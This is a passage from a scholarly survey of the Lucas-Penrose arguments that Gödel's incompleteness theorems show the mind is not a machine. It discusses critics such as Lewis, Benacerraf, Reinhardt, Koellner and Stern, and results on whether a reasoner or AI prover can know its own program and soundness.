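But a mechanist who does not know whether S is consistent has not admitted that it is inconsistent. Someone could have good experimental evidence that a system matches human mathematics and still be unable to prove that it is consistent. And if Lucas can take the mechanist's word that S is consistent, the machine should be able to do the same, and it can derive G(S) once it has Con(S) as a premise. Lucas would say that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine, but he also used an extra premise, which he got from the mechanist.

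Lucas also argued that people can establish consistency informally, without a proof in any formal system. Raatikainen replies that if such arguments are less certain than a proof, they do not threaten mechanism, since machines can have uncertain evidence too. If they are as certain as a proof, Lucas is claiming that people have proofs that nobody could ever formalize. Gödel's theorem does not imply that such proofs exist, because although each system leaves some truth unproved, a stronger system can prove it.

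People might also be inconsistent machines. Lucas considered a machine whose contradictions are kept hidden, for example by rejecting the longer of two proofs whenever their conclusions conflict. He thought this too arbitrary to count as reasoning, because the machine would apply a rule of inference on one occasion but not on another. That is a fair criticism of that machine, but Krajewski points out that a contradiction can also go unnoticed without such a rule. Large programs often work well for years despite bugs, and the logician Gottlob Frege did not notice that his system was inconsistent.

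In his retrospective *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas was encouraged that his critics disagreed about where he had gone wrong. Some say people may be consistent machines that cannot know it, and others say people may be inconsistent machines. Krajewski answers that these objections work together, because people are either consistent or not, and Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

### How Lucas would verify the theorems he needs

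David Lewis thought these criticisms missed something true in Lucas's argument. In *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969), he interprets Lucas as defending an extra rule of inference that allows us to infer from any set of sentences that the set is consistent. The rule never leads from truth to falsehood, because a set of true sentences is always consistent.

Lewis uses "Lucas arithmetic" for everything that follows from PA's axioms by ordinary logic and this rule. No program can list exactly these theorems. If one could, Lucas arithmetic would prove its own consistency by the rule, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So if Lucas could produce every theorem of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine.

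Lewis sees no reason to believe that Lucas can recognize every theorem of Lucas arithmetic. The extra rule can take infinitely many premises, so some proofs are infinitely long. Even finite proofs are hard to check, because a statement in arithmetic that a set is consistent has to refer to the set through a program that lists it. To check a use of the rule, Lucas would have to confirm that the program lists all the given sentences and will never list any others. Turing proved that no program can decide such questions in general. Lucas may well be able to prove statements that are unprovable in PA, but he could still be a machine if there are some theorems of Lucas arithmetic that he cannot recognize.

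In a rejoinder also titled *Lucas against Mechanism* (1970), Lucas replied that he needs only one theorem for each machine. The mechanist has to specify the machine first, and Lucas then looks for a sentence that this machine cannot produce. Going second makes his task smaller, but he still has to know that the sentence is true. That requires knowing that the machine is consistent, and he doesn't learn that from the mechanist's specification.

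### The argument as a dialogue

Lucas insisted that his argument was a way to refute each particular mechanist, and that it depended on the mechanist's claim. Lewis (1979) replies in *Lucas Against Mechanism II* that if Lucas asserts a machine's Gödel sentence because someone has claimed that he is that machine, then what he asserts depends on what people tell him, just as a machine's output can depend on its input.

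For example, suppose a program normally lists the theorems of PA, but adds Con(PA) when someone tells it which program it is. Like Lucas, it responds to being identified as a particular machine by producing a true sentence that was not in its ordinary output. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because the program's output is now that of PA with Con(PA) added, and it does not include the consistency statement for that larger system.

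Lucas might instead respond with a sentence saying that the machine's output *after* the accusation is consistent. If he is the machine, this sentence is part of the output it describes. Gödel's theorem then implies that the output is inconsistent, so the sentence is false. Lucas can say that his ordinary arithmetic is trustworthy, but that doesn't show that it remains consistent when he adds the new sentence. Under either reading, he fails to prove that he is not the machine.

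### Programs that nobody can survey

In a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Putnam (1995) argues that Penrose overlooked programs that people could write down but not understand. Penrose considered programs simple enough for people to "appreciate in a perfectly conscious way" and programs too complex for anyone to write down. Putnam imagines a program that fills a book the size of the New York telephone directory. It might produce exactly the mathematics that people can justify, although nobody who read the code could tell that it did.

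Penrose argued that it would be strange if a rule we could not justify always led to results we could justify. Putnam finds this slightly plausible for simple rules, but not for the rule "run the program in this book and accept whatever it outputs".

Lucas discusses the problem of length in his 1996 talk. He says he could get help from other mathematicians, and computers could translate the code into a more readable language. This would help him write down the Gödel sentence, which is routine once the system is specified, but it would not necessarily help him find out whether the program is consistent. People can understand every line of a short program and still not know whether it will ever halt.

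Penrose also tried to show directly that people could recognize the soundness of their own algorithm. He treated the algorithm as a set of axioms and rules, and argued that people would see that each axiom was true and each rule valid, since they could hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers objects that a program resembling a brain has no such parts. It might be a large network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Craig's lemma guarantees a formal system with the same consequences, but its axioms or rules may be as hard to assess as the original program.

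In the construction described earlier, each axiom just repeats one of the program's outputs. To see that all the axioms are true, a person would have to see that every output is true, which is the same problem as before.

### Whether mathematical thought is one formal system

The logician Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. He listed several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. For example, Penrose states that adding Con(F) to a consistent system F always gives another consistent system. This is false when F is PA with ¬Con(PA) added. That system is consistent, but Con(F) implies Con(PA), so adding Con(F) produces a contradiction. A person who repeatedly adds consistency statements therefore needs a starting system that is more than just consistent. Feferman did not think these errors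 by themselves undermined Penrose's conclusions.

Feferman's main objections are philosophical. Penrose assumes that people recognize a system's soundness by grasping what its axioms are about. Feferman replies that there are other ways to become confident in a system's consistency. He also doubts that the axioms of set theory describe a definite subject matter. Logicians have often shown that one system is consistent if another, more convincing one is. All the mathematics used in science appears to need only a system that they can reduce to PA in this way. Such a reduction is an ordinary proof, so a machine could check it too.

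Feferman also doubted that a formal system is a useful model of mathematical thinking. A machine could search for a proof by generating every proof in turn until one ended with the required statement, but mathematicians don't work like this. They rely on experience, insight and informal reasoning, and a machine could check only the finished proof. Feferman thought that machines could not share this kind of understanding. However, current AI provers don't generate every proof in turn either, so we can learn little about how a prover finds theorems from a list of those it could produce.

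### Which human the argument is about

The mechanist's claim is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects the whole dispute. Shapiro (1998), in *Incompleteness, Mechanism, and Optimism*, describes it as a claim about the arithmetic that one human, or all human mathematicians together, "will ever or can ever know". People will only ever know a finite list, and for any finite list there is a machine that can produce it. Lucas accepts this and says a computer could one day show a complete film of his life. He is concerned with what a living person could still do.

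What people could do depends on how idealized they are. Actual mathematicians die, lose interest and make mistakes. Penrose says the mistakes do not matter because mathematicians correct them. Putnam replies that a program simulating these mathematicians would also have to be able to revise its conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

An ideal mathematician never makes mistakes and never runs out of time. Putnam points out that even if scientists discovered the program that an actual brain runs, that would not tell them what program an ideal mathematician would run, because "ideal" is a standard for how people ought to reason. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) grants Lucas and Penrose a very strong idealization, in which the mind knows every truth of elementary logic, even though most of these truths have more symbols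 than the observable universe has particles.

A fair comparison matches an ideal human with unlimited time to a machine with unlimited time and memory, and a fallible human to a fallible machine. Lucas allows the machine infinite memory, so he does not give the human an unfair advantage in this respect. But unlimited time alone does not enable anyone to recognize which systems are consistent.

### Consistency and the Riemann hypothesis

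Koellner uses a famous problem to show how hard it can be to judge consistency. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The logician Georg Kreisel showed that it can be stated as a Π1 sentence, R, which says that every whole number passes a certain computable test. Consider the system PA + R, which is PA with R as an additional axiom:

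1. Suppose R is false. Then some number fails the test, and PA can prove this by calculation. PA therefore proves ¬R, so PA + R is inconsistent.
2. Suppose PA + R is inconsistent. Then PA proves ¬R. Since PA proves only truths, R is false.

PA + R is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was open when Koellner wrote in 2018, so nobody could tell whether PA + R was consistent, even though its axioms are easy to state and only R is in doubt.

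In November 2026, a proof produced with AI showed that the hypothesis is true, so PA + R is consistent. Mathematicians now know this from the proof, which took 167 years to find. If people already had the ability that Lucas's step 4 describes, they could have used it to solve the problem much earlier.

Koellner considers the reply that an ideal mind could always have settled the hypothesis in principle. But the same reasoning applies to every Π1 sentence. Someone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could also tell whether any given Π1 sentence is true, by adding it to PA and checking whether the result is consistent. These sentences include every statement that a particular program runs forever, and Turing proved that no program can decide all of those correctly. Such a person would be an oracle for Π1 truth, the logicians' term for an imaginary device that answers every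 question of this kind. An oracle would surpass every machine, but assuming that people are oracles assumes what Lucas set out to prove.

Lucas could make the weaker claim that he recognizes every consistent system as consistent but may never reach a verdict on the inconsistent ones. No machine could do even this. A program that did could run alongside another that searches for contradictions, and together they would decide whether any given system is consistent, which no program can do.

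Krajewski presents a general theorem about Lucas's strategy, and a short argument shows why the strategy runs into difficulty. Suppose Lucas had a fixed procedure for replying to every consistent machine with a sentence that the machine could not produce. A program could then list all his replies and everything that follows from them. If the program's output were consistent, the procedure would have to give a reply that the program could not produce. But the program produces all his replies, so they must contradict one another.

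Lucas denies that he uses a fixed procedure. After infinitely many additions to a machine, the mechanist can keep adding further stages. Numbering these stages requires transfinite ordinals, and no program can name all the ones the mechanist may need. Lucas says that people can invent new names as necessary, "not according to some rule but by the exercise of ingenuity". This avoids the contradiction, but the dispute is about whether human ingenuity can go beyond every program. In *Satan stultified* (1968), his reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

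### Human checkers and machine checkers

A machine can also produce another machine's Gödel sentence, as Lucas proposes to do. For example, a program that lists the consequences of PA and Con(PA) produces the Gödel sentence of PA, which a program restricted to PA cannot produce. The stronger program is still a machine, but it has an axiom that the weaker one lacks, and the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

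In 1962, C. H. Whiteley tried to turn Lucas's argument against him with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" (discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent. If he doesn't, other people can see that it is true and say so. The example is less precise than Gödel's, because it is not a sentence of arithmetic and "consistently assert" has no exact definition. But it does suggest that people, like machines, can be unable to assert a truth about themselves that others can assert.

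Suppose a mathematician and a second AI program each examine an AI prover that proves exactly the theorems of a system S. Both can write down the Gödel sentence G(S) and prove that it is true if S is consistent. To conclude that G(S) is true, the mathematician needs a reason to believe that S is consistent, such as a proof from other axioms, a convincing interpretation of S, or a long record without contradictions. The program can use the same proof and record. The mathematician may understand the interpretation better or have more relevant experience, and that would be a good reason to prefer the human verdict in that case. Gödel's theorem does not provide such a reason or exempt the mathematician's own reasoning from the need for outside support.

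## What a machine can know about which machine it is

In self-certification, a reasoner assesses the consistency of its own program. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967, reconstructed Lucas's argument, stating every assumption. He found that Gödel's theorems allow a person to be a machine but limit what that person could find out about the machine.

### Three conditions that cannot all hold

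Benacerraf uses S for the set of sentences that he can prove by any correct method, and S* for everything that follows from S by elementary logic. He can prove only truths, so S* is consistent. This reasoning is itself a proof, so the statement that S* is consistent belongs to S. Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, because nothing so far implies that a program could list S*. Benacerraf then supposes that some program W meets three conditions:

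1. He can prove that W's output contains basic arithmetic.
2. He can prove that W's output is part of S*.
3. W's output contains everything in S*.

The second condition and the consistency of S* let him prove that W's output is consistent. The first condition lets him express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(W). W's output includes Con(W) by the third condition, so W is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. But W's output is part of S*, which is consistent, so the three conditions contradict each other.

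Lucas would reject the third condition and conclude that no program can match him. Benacerraf points out that rejecting either of the others also removes the contradiction. A program could produce everything Lucas can prove, as long as Lucas cannot prove both of the first two facts about it. Benacerraf writes that "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one". A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program.

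The limit also applies to copies. If Benacerraf had a second machine running his own program and could read its code, he could not prove the first two conditions for that machine either, even if he did not know the program was his.

To write down Con(W), the statement that program W is consistent, a reasoner needs W's code. Descriptions such as "the program in this sealed box" or "whatever program I run" do not supply it. A shopkeeper may know that her shop makes a profit, yet be unable to tell whether an unlabelled set of accounts shows a profit, even though the accounts are hers. In the same way, a reasoner can know that her own beliefs are consistent without knowing Con(W) for the program W that generates them.

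Lucas replied that he would never face a sealed box, because the mechanist has to specify the machine first. This answers the point about descriptions, but not the earlier objection that knowing the machine's specification is not enough to know whether it is consistent.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel had reached a similar position in a 1951 lecture. He distinguished objective mathematics, meaning all mathematical truths, from subjective mathematics, meaning everything that people could prove. Logicians now write K for what an idealized reasoner could come to know by any mathematical proof, and call the sentences in K absolutely provable. Gödel's disjunction is the claim that at least one of the following holds:

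- No program lists exactly the sentences in K.
- Some true sentence is absolutely undecidable, meaning that neither it nor its negation is in K.

The informal proof starts by supposing that the first claim is false, so that some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences in K. Everything in K is true, so F is sound. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true sentence φ that F does not prove, so φ is not in K. The negation of φ is false, so it is not in K either. Therefore φ is absolutely undecidable.

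*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner) recounts that Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond it, but he did not think he could prove either claim.

Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, disputes that Gödel established even the disjunction. The purely mathematical part, which follows easily from Tarski's theorem about truth, is that any set of arithmetical sentences differs either from the set of all true ones or from the set of theorems of every formal system. To get a claim about people, Gödel applies this result to K, which requires assuming that K is a definite set. Avron sees no reason to believe that it is. Mathematicians have disagreed about what counts as a proof. For most of history,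 nearly all of them rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but most now accept such proofs.

This objection is serious when K represents human knowledge. It is weaker for an AI prover with fixed code, a fixed source of random numbers and no outside input, because the prover's output is a definite set. The disjunction is also simpler for such a prover. A program lists the output, so if every sentence in it is true, there are true sentences that the prover will never prove or refute.

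### Axioms for what a reasoner can know

Nobody has an agreed definition of K, so logicians have written down axioms for it instead. Epistemic arithmetic, or EA, which William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed in the 1980s, adds a symbol K to the language of PA. Kφ means that the ideal reasoner can know φ. There are four basic axioms:

1. Kφ, if φ is a truth of elementary logic.
2. If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ.
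3. Kφ → φ.
4. Kφ → KKφ.

The first two axioms mean that the reasoner knows all of logic and everything that follows from what she knows. The third means that whatever she knows is true, and the fourth that when she knows something, she knows that she knows it. EA also includes the statement that she knows PA's axioms and these four. K(Kφ → φ) therefore holds, which means that she knows the third axiom, a reflection principle for her own knowledge.

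EA avoids the limit that Löb's theorem puts on such principles. Löb's self-referential sentence depends on □ applying to code numbers. In EA, K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so the same construction isn't available.

If K did apply to code numbers, there would be a sentence δ equivalent to "δ cannot be known", or ¬Kδ. Suppose Kδ. Then δ is true by the third axiom, and so ¬Kδ. This contradicts the supposition, so ¬Kδ holds, and so does δ. The reasoner has now proved δ, so she can know it, and Kδ holds, which contradicts ¬Kδ. John Myhill and Richard Montague published results of this kind in the early 1960s. Benacerraf found a similar contradiction in the assumptions behind his own argument, and admitted in an appendix that it cast serious doubt on his results. EA makes it possible to recover much of what he wanted without the contradiction.

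A larger system, EAT, adds a predicate for truth, so it can express "everything that F proves is true". The predicate is typed, meaning it applies only to sentences that do not contain the word "true". This excludes the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would otherwise be true if and only if it was not true. Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction.

### Knowing that one is a machine and knowing which machine

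Reinhardt also distinguished three versions of mechanism, which differ in what the reasoner knows about the machine. In the table, F_e is the e-th system on a list of all formal systems, and K = F_e means that F_e proves exactly the arithmetical sentences the reasoner can know.

| Thesis | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine matches the reasoner | ∃e (K = F_e) | Consistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |
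| The reasoner knows that some machine matches her | K∃e (K = F_e) | Consistent with EAT (Carlson) |
| Of some particular machine, the reasoner knows that it matches her | ∃e K(K = F_e) | EAT refutes it (Reinhardt) |

The last two differ only in the order of "knows" and "some machine", but the order matters. Someone who runs a lottery knows that one of the tickets will win, but not which one. According to these results, an ideal reasoner could likewise know that she is one of the machines on the list without knowing which one.

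The refutation of the last thesis shows why she cannot know which:

1. Suppose the reasoner knows that F_e proves exactly what she can know.
2. She also knows that whatever she can know is true, so she knows that everything F_e proves is true.
3. A sound system is consistent, so she knows Con(F_e).
4. F_e proves whatever she can know, so F_e proves Con(F_e). By Gödel's theorem, F_e is inconsistent, which contradicts its soundness.

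Since the first thesis is consistent with EAT, nobody can prove from EAT's axioms alone that the mind is not a machine. Koellner thinks these axioms cover every assumption that Lucas and Penrose made explicitly in their early arguments, so those arguments need a further assumption. A thesis can be consistent with a set of axioms and still be false, so the consistency result is not evidence that people are machines.

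Reinhardt conjectured that the second thesis is also consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. The proof is difficult because the machine has to know its own truthfulness. Adding "whatever I know is true" to a machine's knowledge changes what the machine knows, and so changes what the statement is about. Carlson divided the machine's knowledge into levels and used advanced results about infinite ordinals. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) proves a weaker version by simpler methods. It shows that an agent whose knowledge is "generic", in a technical sense, "can be taught its own truthfulness and still remain truthful".

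A reasoner who knows that she is some machine might try to find out which one by testing candidates. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, explains that by Rice's theorem, no program can examine every other program's code and correctly decide which ones list exactly the sentences in K. The theorem still allows the reasoner to recognize one particular program as her own by some special insight, but Reinhardt's refutation rules that out if the insight has to be a proof.

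Reinhardt's work also covers partial knowledge of one's program. If the reasoner knows that everything the system F proves is true, then F does not prove everything she can know, as in Penrose's first argument. If instead she knows that F proves everything she can know, then she cannot know that F is consistent. For example, an AI prover might output a theorem only after a checker for F has accepted the proof. The prover may be able to show from its own design that all its outputs are theorems of F, but if F is consistent, it will never output Con(F).

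### A machine that knows its own program

Gödel told Hao Wang that if a theorem-proving computer matched human mathematical intuition, people would either not know its exact specification or not know that it works correctly. Carlson's machine is an example of the first possibility, since it knows that it is truthful but not which machine it is. Alexander's machine is an example of the second, since it knows its own code but not that it works correctly. An early version of Alexander's machine appears in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011).

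Alexander starts with a separate set of axioms for each number n. The set for n contains PA, the first, second and fourth axioms for K, and the statement "I know φ exactly when program n lists φ" for each sentence φ. It also includes the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. Some program lists everything that follows from the set, but it will usually not be program n, so a machine with these axioms would usually be mistaken about its own code.

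Alexander finds a number that works by using Kleene's recursion theorem, which also guarantees that some program prints its own source code. The theorem guarantees an n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of the axioms for n. The machine's belief that it is program n is then correct.

The axioms for n do not include K(Kφ → φ), so the machine does not know that what it knows is true. Alexander nevertheless proves, from outside the machine, that everything it knows is true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explains that the truthfulness axiom still holds for the machine, but the machine no longer knows it. Without this knowledge, the machine cannot take step 2 of Reinhardt's refutation, and the contradiction does not arise.

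A machine can know exactly what its code is or know that all its conclusions are true, but not both. If an AI prover can reason about itself as well as EA's reasoner can, an engineer cannot consistently give it both a correct axiom describing its own source code and the general axiom that whatever it proves is true.

Alexander also describes families of machines, ranked so that no sequence of them goes down forever. In one family, every machine knows the codes of all the machines, including its own, and knows that those ranked below it are truthful. A machine can therefore know both the code and the truthfulness of another machine, even though it cannot know both about itself. In a second family, each machine knows the codes of those below it and knows that they and it are truthful. It knows that it has a code, but not what that code is. Neither kind of family can exist if the ranking contains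 an endless descending sequence and the machines also know some elementary facts about ordinals.

### Evidence about one's program from outside

All of these limits concern what a reasoner can know by mathematical proof, and people usually learn about machines by other means. Chalmers points out that someone might study her brain and discover which system F captures her reasoning. She would be using perception, which F's axioms and rules do not provide. F can learn with outside help that it is consistent, and a contradiction arises only if F could establish this entirely from its own resources. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, adds that a person who cannot prove that she is machine number e may still have very good inductive evidence for it.

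An AI prover can get such evidence more easily than a person can. Its engineers can tell it which file contains its code, and it can compare the file with the program in the computer's memory. If its outputs also have a long record without contradictions, it can reasonably conclude that the program is probably consistent. This reasoning depends on the engineers' honesty, the accuracy of the comparison and the relevance of the record. It is not a proof in F, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it.

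However, the prover must treat its evidence about which machine it is as evidence, not as an axiom. Suppose it adds "my theorems are exactly those of F" to its axioms, with the same status as the axioms of arithmetic. If F did not already prove this statement, the prover now has a theorem that F lacks, so adopting the statement made it false, even though it was true before.

### Penrose's second argument

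The idea of adding "I am F" to F is also central to a second argument in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*. It avoids the main objection to Lucas, because the mathematician does not need to inspect F and see that it is consistent. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs it in detail. In slightly simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that F proves exactly what I can know.
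2. I can know only truths, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an additional axiom. By supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. F′ is therefore consistent. Its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now established, without assuming that I am F, that *if* I am F, then G(F′) is true.
5. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, so F proves the conditional in step 4.
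6. F′ contains F and has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 3, so I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to any system F, even a program too long for anyone to survey, because the mathematician infers that F is sound by supposing that F is her own program.

Chalmers thought this argument avoided the obvious flaws in earlier ones. He read it as showing that a person cannot know that she is F. This would still threaten AI, because it would apply even to someone who discovered her program empirically. But he concluded that the fault was in her claim to know that she is sound, because he and McCullough had derived a contradiction from such a claim without mentioning any program.

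Stern traces the problem to two principles that the argument needs, that whatever the mathematician can know is true and that she can know whatever she has proved. Given both, each step is valid. But the mathematician has to apply the idea of knowledge to sentences that are themselves about what she can know, such as "I am F". EA's restriction on K then no longer applies, and the sentence δ from earlier, which is equivalent to "δ cannot be known", makes the two principles contradict each other. The same premises therefore prove that the mathematician *is* F as well. Stern notes that Shapiro, in 2003, and Chalmers had already pointed out the inconsistency.

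Restricting the principles does not rescue Penrose's argument. If they cover only arithmetical sentences, they do not cover "I am F", and steps 2 and 5 fail. Knowledge could instead be divided into a hierarchy of kinds, each applying only to sentences about lower kinds, a proposal Stern says Shapiro also discussed. The problem then reappears at every level, and Penrose never reaches a conclusion about knowledge in general. The principles could also exclude only paradoxical sentences, but for Penrose's purposes a program would have to be able to identify them, and the most promising definitions of "paradoxical" do not allow this.

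One could also try to derive step 5 without the principle that whatever has been proved can be known. If the mathematician is reasoning in F, then F proves whatever she has just proved. This version is consistent, but it requires her to know that she is reasoning in F. It therefore shows only that she cannot both be F and know that she is, which Reinhardt had already proved.

"I am F" has a related ambiguity. It can mean that the mathematician works in the same way as F, or only that the two have the same outputs. Stern refers to work by Per Lindström, Shapiro and Koellner on this distinction. The arguments here concern outputs. Stern also cites Lindström and Benacerraf, who doubt that even an idealized mind could recognize the consistency of every consistent system. Penrose's second argument was meant to avoid relying on that ability, but it relies on contradictory principles instead.

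### Truth that applies to itself

Gödel thought solving paradoxes like the one about δ would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner and Stern each tested this idea by tracing the paradoxes of knowledge back to truth. Both replaced the axiom Kφ → φ with the principle that everything known is true, and used a consistent theory of truth to prevent contradictions.

EAT's typed truth predicate is too limited for this purpose. The mathematician is supposed to know that everything she knows is true, but a typed predicate cannot apply to this principle because it contains the word "true". A type-free predicate can apply to such sentences, but it has to follow weaker rules to avoid the liar paradox.

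Stern finds that Penrose's argument needs rules that are too strong. For the claim in step 2 that F′ is sound, it needs the rule that if φ, then φ is true. It also needs truth to carry over from φ and "if φ then ψ" to ψ, since F′ contains everything that follows from its axioms. Finally, for arithmetical sentences, φ has to be equivalent to "φ is true", so that the mathematician can get from the truth of G(F′) to G(F′) itself. Let λ be a liar sentence, equivalent to "λ is not true". The rules then lead to a contradiction:

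1. If λ, then λ is true by the first rule. But λ is equivalent to "λ is not true". So not λ.
2. Since not λ, it follows that λ is true.
3. By step 1 and the first rule, "not λ" is true as well.
4. Everything follows from λ and "not λ" by logic, so 0 = 1 is true by the second rule.
5. By the third rule, 0 = 1.

Stern also tried limiting the first rule to sentences without the word "true", but a contradiction still follows, this time from δ. He concludes that Penrose's argument is incoherent, at least in any straightforward reconstruction.

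### Koellner's system DTK

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, studied the argument in a consistent system called DTK. DTK extends a theory of truth by Feferman in which some sentences are determinate, meaning roughly that they have a definite truth value. These include all arithmetical sentences but not the liar sentence. In DTK, φ is equivalent to "φ is true" if φ is determinate, and someone who proves φ can be said to know it only if φ is also provably determinate.

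DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument is invalid in it. "I am F" is a claim about every sentence in the language, including paradoxical ones, so it is not determinate. Penrose treats sentences built from "I am F" as true and known, and DTK allows neither. Koellner also shows that, for arithmetical sentences, DTK can neither prove nor refute either side of the disjunction: that the mind surpasses every machine, or that there are absolutely undecidable sentences. Stronger axioms for K do not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not either.

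*Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern, 2018) gives an example of a theory of truth that does lead to a different result. In this theory, KF, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is true, and whatever is true holds. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not true", and suppose that F proves exactly what a mathematician can know. F uses classical logic, so it proves "λ or not λ". The mathematician can therefore know this sentence, which makes it true, so either λ or "not λ" is true. If λ is true, then "not λ" holds by the definition of λ. If "not λ" is true, then "not λ" holds because whatever is true holds. So "not λ" holds in both cases. But "not λ" implies that λ is true, and therefore that λ holds, which is a contradiction. It seems to follow that the mathematician is not F, whatever F is.

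However, the proof uses F only to show that the mathematician can know "λ or not λ". In KF, the same contradiction follows for anyone who knows this sentence, whether or not a program generates her knowledge. So the proof shows that, in this theory, someone who knows only truths does not know every truth of classical logic, which has nothing to do with computation. Stern does not find the argument convincing either, because it relies on an odd feature of KF, and KF cannot prove that the argument's conclusion is true.

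In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) defend part of Penrose's argument. They show that the two steps Koellner rejects become legitimate if "I am F" concerns only arithmetical sentences. But the argument then reaches a weaker conclusion, that if some system F proves exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can know, people can also know at least one non-arithmetical sentence that F does not prove.

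Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, use this result to argue that no machine is equivalent to the mind. For any system F, they prove that at least one of these holds:

- People can know a non-arithmetical sentence that F does not prove.
- People can know an arithmetical sentence that F does not prove.
- F proves an arithmetical sentence that people cannot know.

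This distinguishes people from any given F, but it does not show that people are better at mathematics. A machine could still match human arithmetic exactly or go beyond it, which Lucas and Penrose claimed was impossible.

Corradini and Galvan add that if F proves an arithmetical sentence that people cannot know, then people cannot know that F is consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only true arithmetical sentences. PA with ¬Con(PA) added is a counterexample to both the assumption and the conclusion. It proves ¬Con(PA), which nobody can know because it is false, yet anyone who knows that PA is consistent can prove that the enlarged system is also consistent.

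The claim is correct if "sound" replaces "consistent". Suppose people could know by proof that an AI prover's arithmetical theorems are all true. They could then know any of these theorems by running the prover, checking that it proves the theorem, and inferring that the theorem is true. So if a prover's theorems include some that people could never know by proof, people could never prove that the prover is sound.

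## Whether self-certification can be justified without proof

People may have good reasons to believe that a prover is sound even if they could never prove it. A doctor's diagnosis or a driver's belief that the brakes work can be justified without proof, as most justified beliefs are. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a system can prove about itself, but they do not settle whether it could have good reasons, short of proof, to believe that it is sound.

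### Kreisel's two suggestions

In *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*, Kreisel (1972) asked whether non-mathematical evidence could establish that a formal system is sound. In *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, Buechner (2020) finds two possible sources of such evidence in Kreisel's brief remarks. One is experience with formal systems, such as Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The other is an abstract interpretation of the system in question, which someone might reach by reflecting on what its terms mean.

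Kreisel himself called the appeal to experience a sham, because people have hardly ever tried to establish soundness by induction, so nobody knows which statistical principles to use. Those principles would have to support the whole system, not just the part people have used so far. He also thought that confidence in *Principia Mathematica* comes from reflection on the intended meaning of the system's terms, not from experience.

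The argument that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent is a simple example of such reflection. Someone who understands "whole number" and "plus" can see that x + 0 = x, and that induction holds for any property of whole numbers. The rules of logic lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem of PA is true, and therefore 0 = 1 is not a theorem. This argument convinces most mathematicians, although PA cannot express the claim that all its theorems are true. Kreisel called the general method "informal rigour", and *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) examines how he used it.

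Reflection can also mislead. Frege chose his axioms by thinking carefully about the concepts involved, and they turned out to be inconsistent. Buechner also raises the possibility that no program can reflect on meaning in this way. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, people have a source of support that machines lack.

### Certainty and justification

Kreisel's doubts about induction seem too strong. Paseau, in *Mathematical instrumentalism, Gödel's theorem, and inductive evidence*, argues that evidence short of proof can justify great confidence that a system is consistent. He grants that a proof might justify somewhat more confidence, for example 0.99 rather than 0.97. But he thinks the difference is only one of degree, because proofs do not give certainty either. A premise may be false, and a long proof may contain an unnoticed mistake. Mathematicians also leave out steps, and they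 judge from experience that someone could fill them in.

Mathematicians already rely on inductive evidence about numbers. Each round of Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers uses a randomly chosen number smaller than the one being tested, and a number that is not prime passes a round with a probability of at most 1/4. The chance that it passes 1,000 independent rounds is at most 1 in 4^1000, or about 1 in 10^602, which is far lower than the chance of a mistake in a long proof.

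One objection is that finitely many cases cannot support a claim about infinitely many. Paseau answers with Bayes's theorem. Let I be a general claim and E the statement that every case checked so far agrees with it. Since I implies E,

Pr(I given E) = Pr(I) ÷ [Pr(I) + Pr(E and not I)].

Suppose someone initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to I, and 0.005 to the possibility that I is false but all the checked cases agree with it. The formula then gives I a probability of 0.5 ÷ 0.505, or about 0.99.

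Kreisel's first doubt is about the second of these numbers. To apply the formula to Con(T), one has to estimate the probability that T is inconsistent and that years of use have failed to reveal it. Frege published his axioms in 1893 and learned that they were inconsistent only when Russell wrote to him in 1902.

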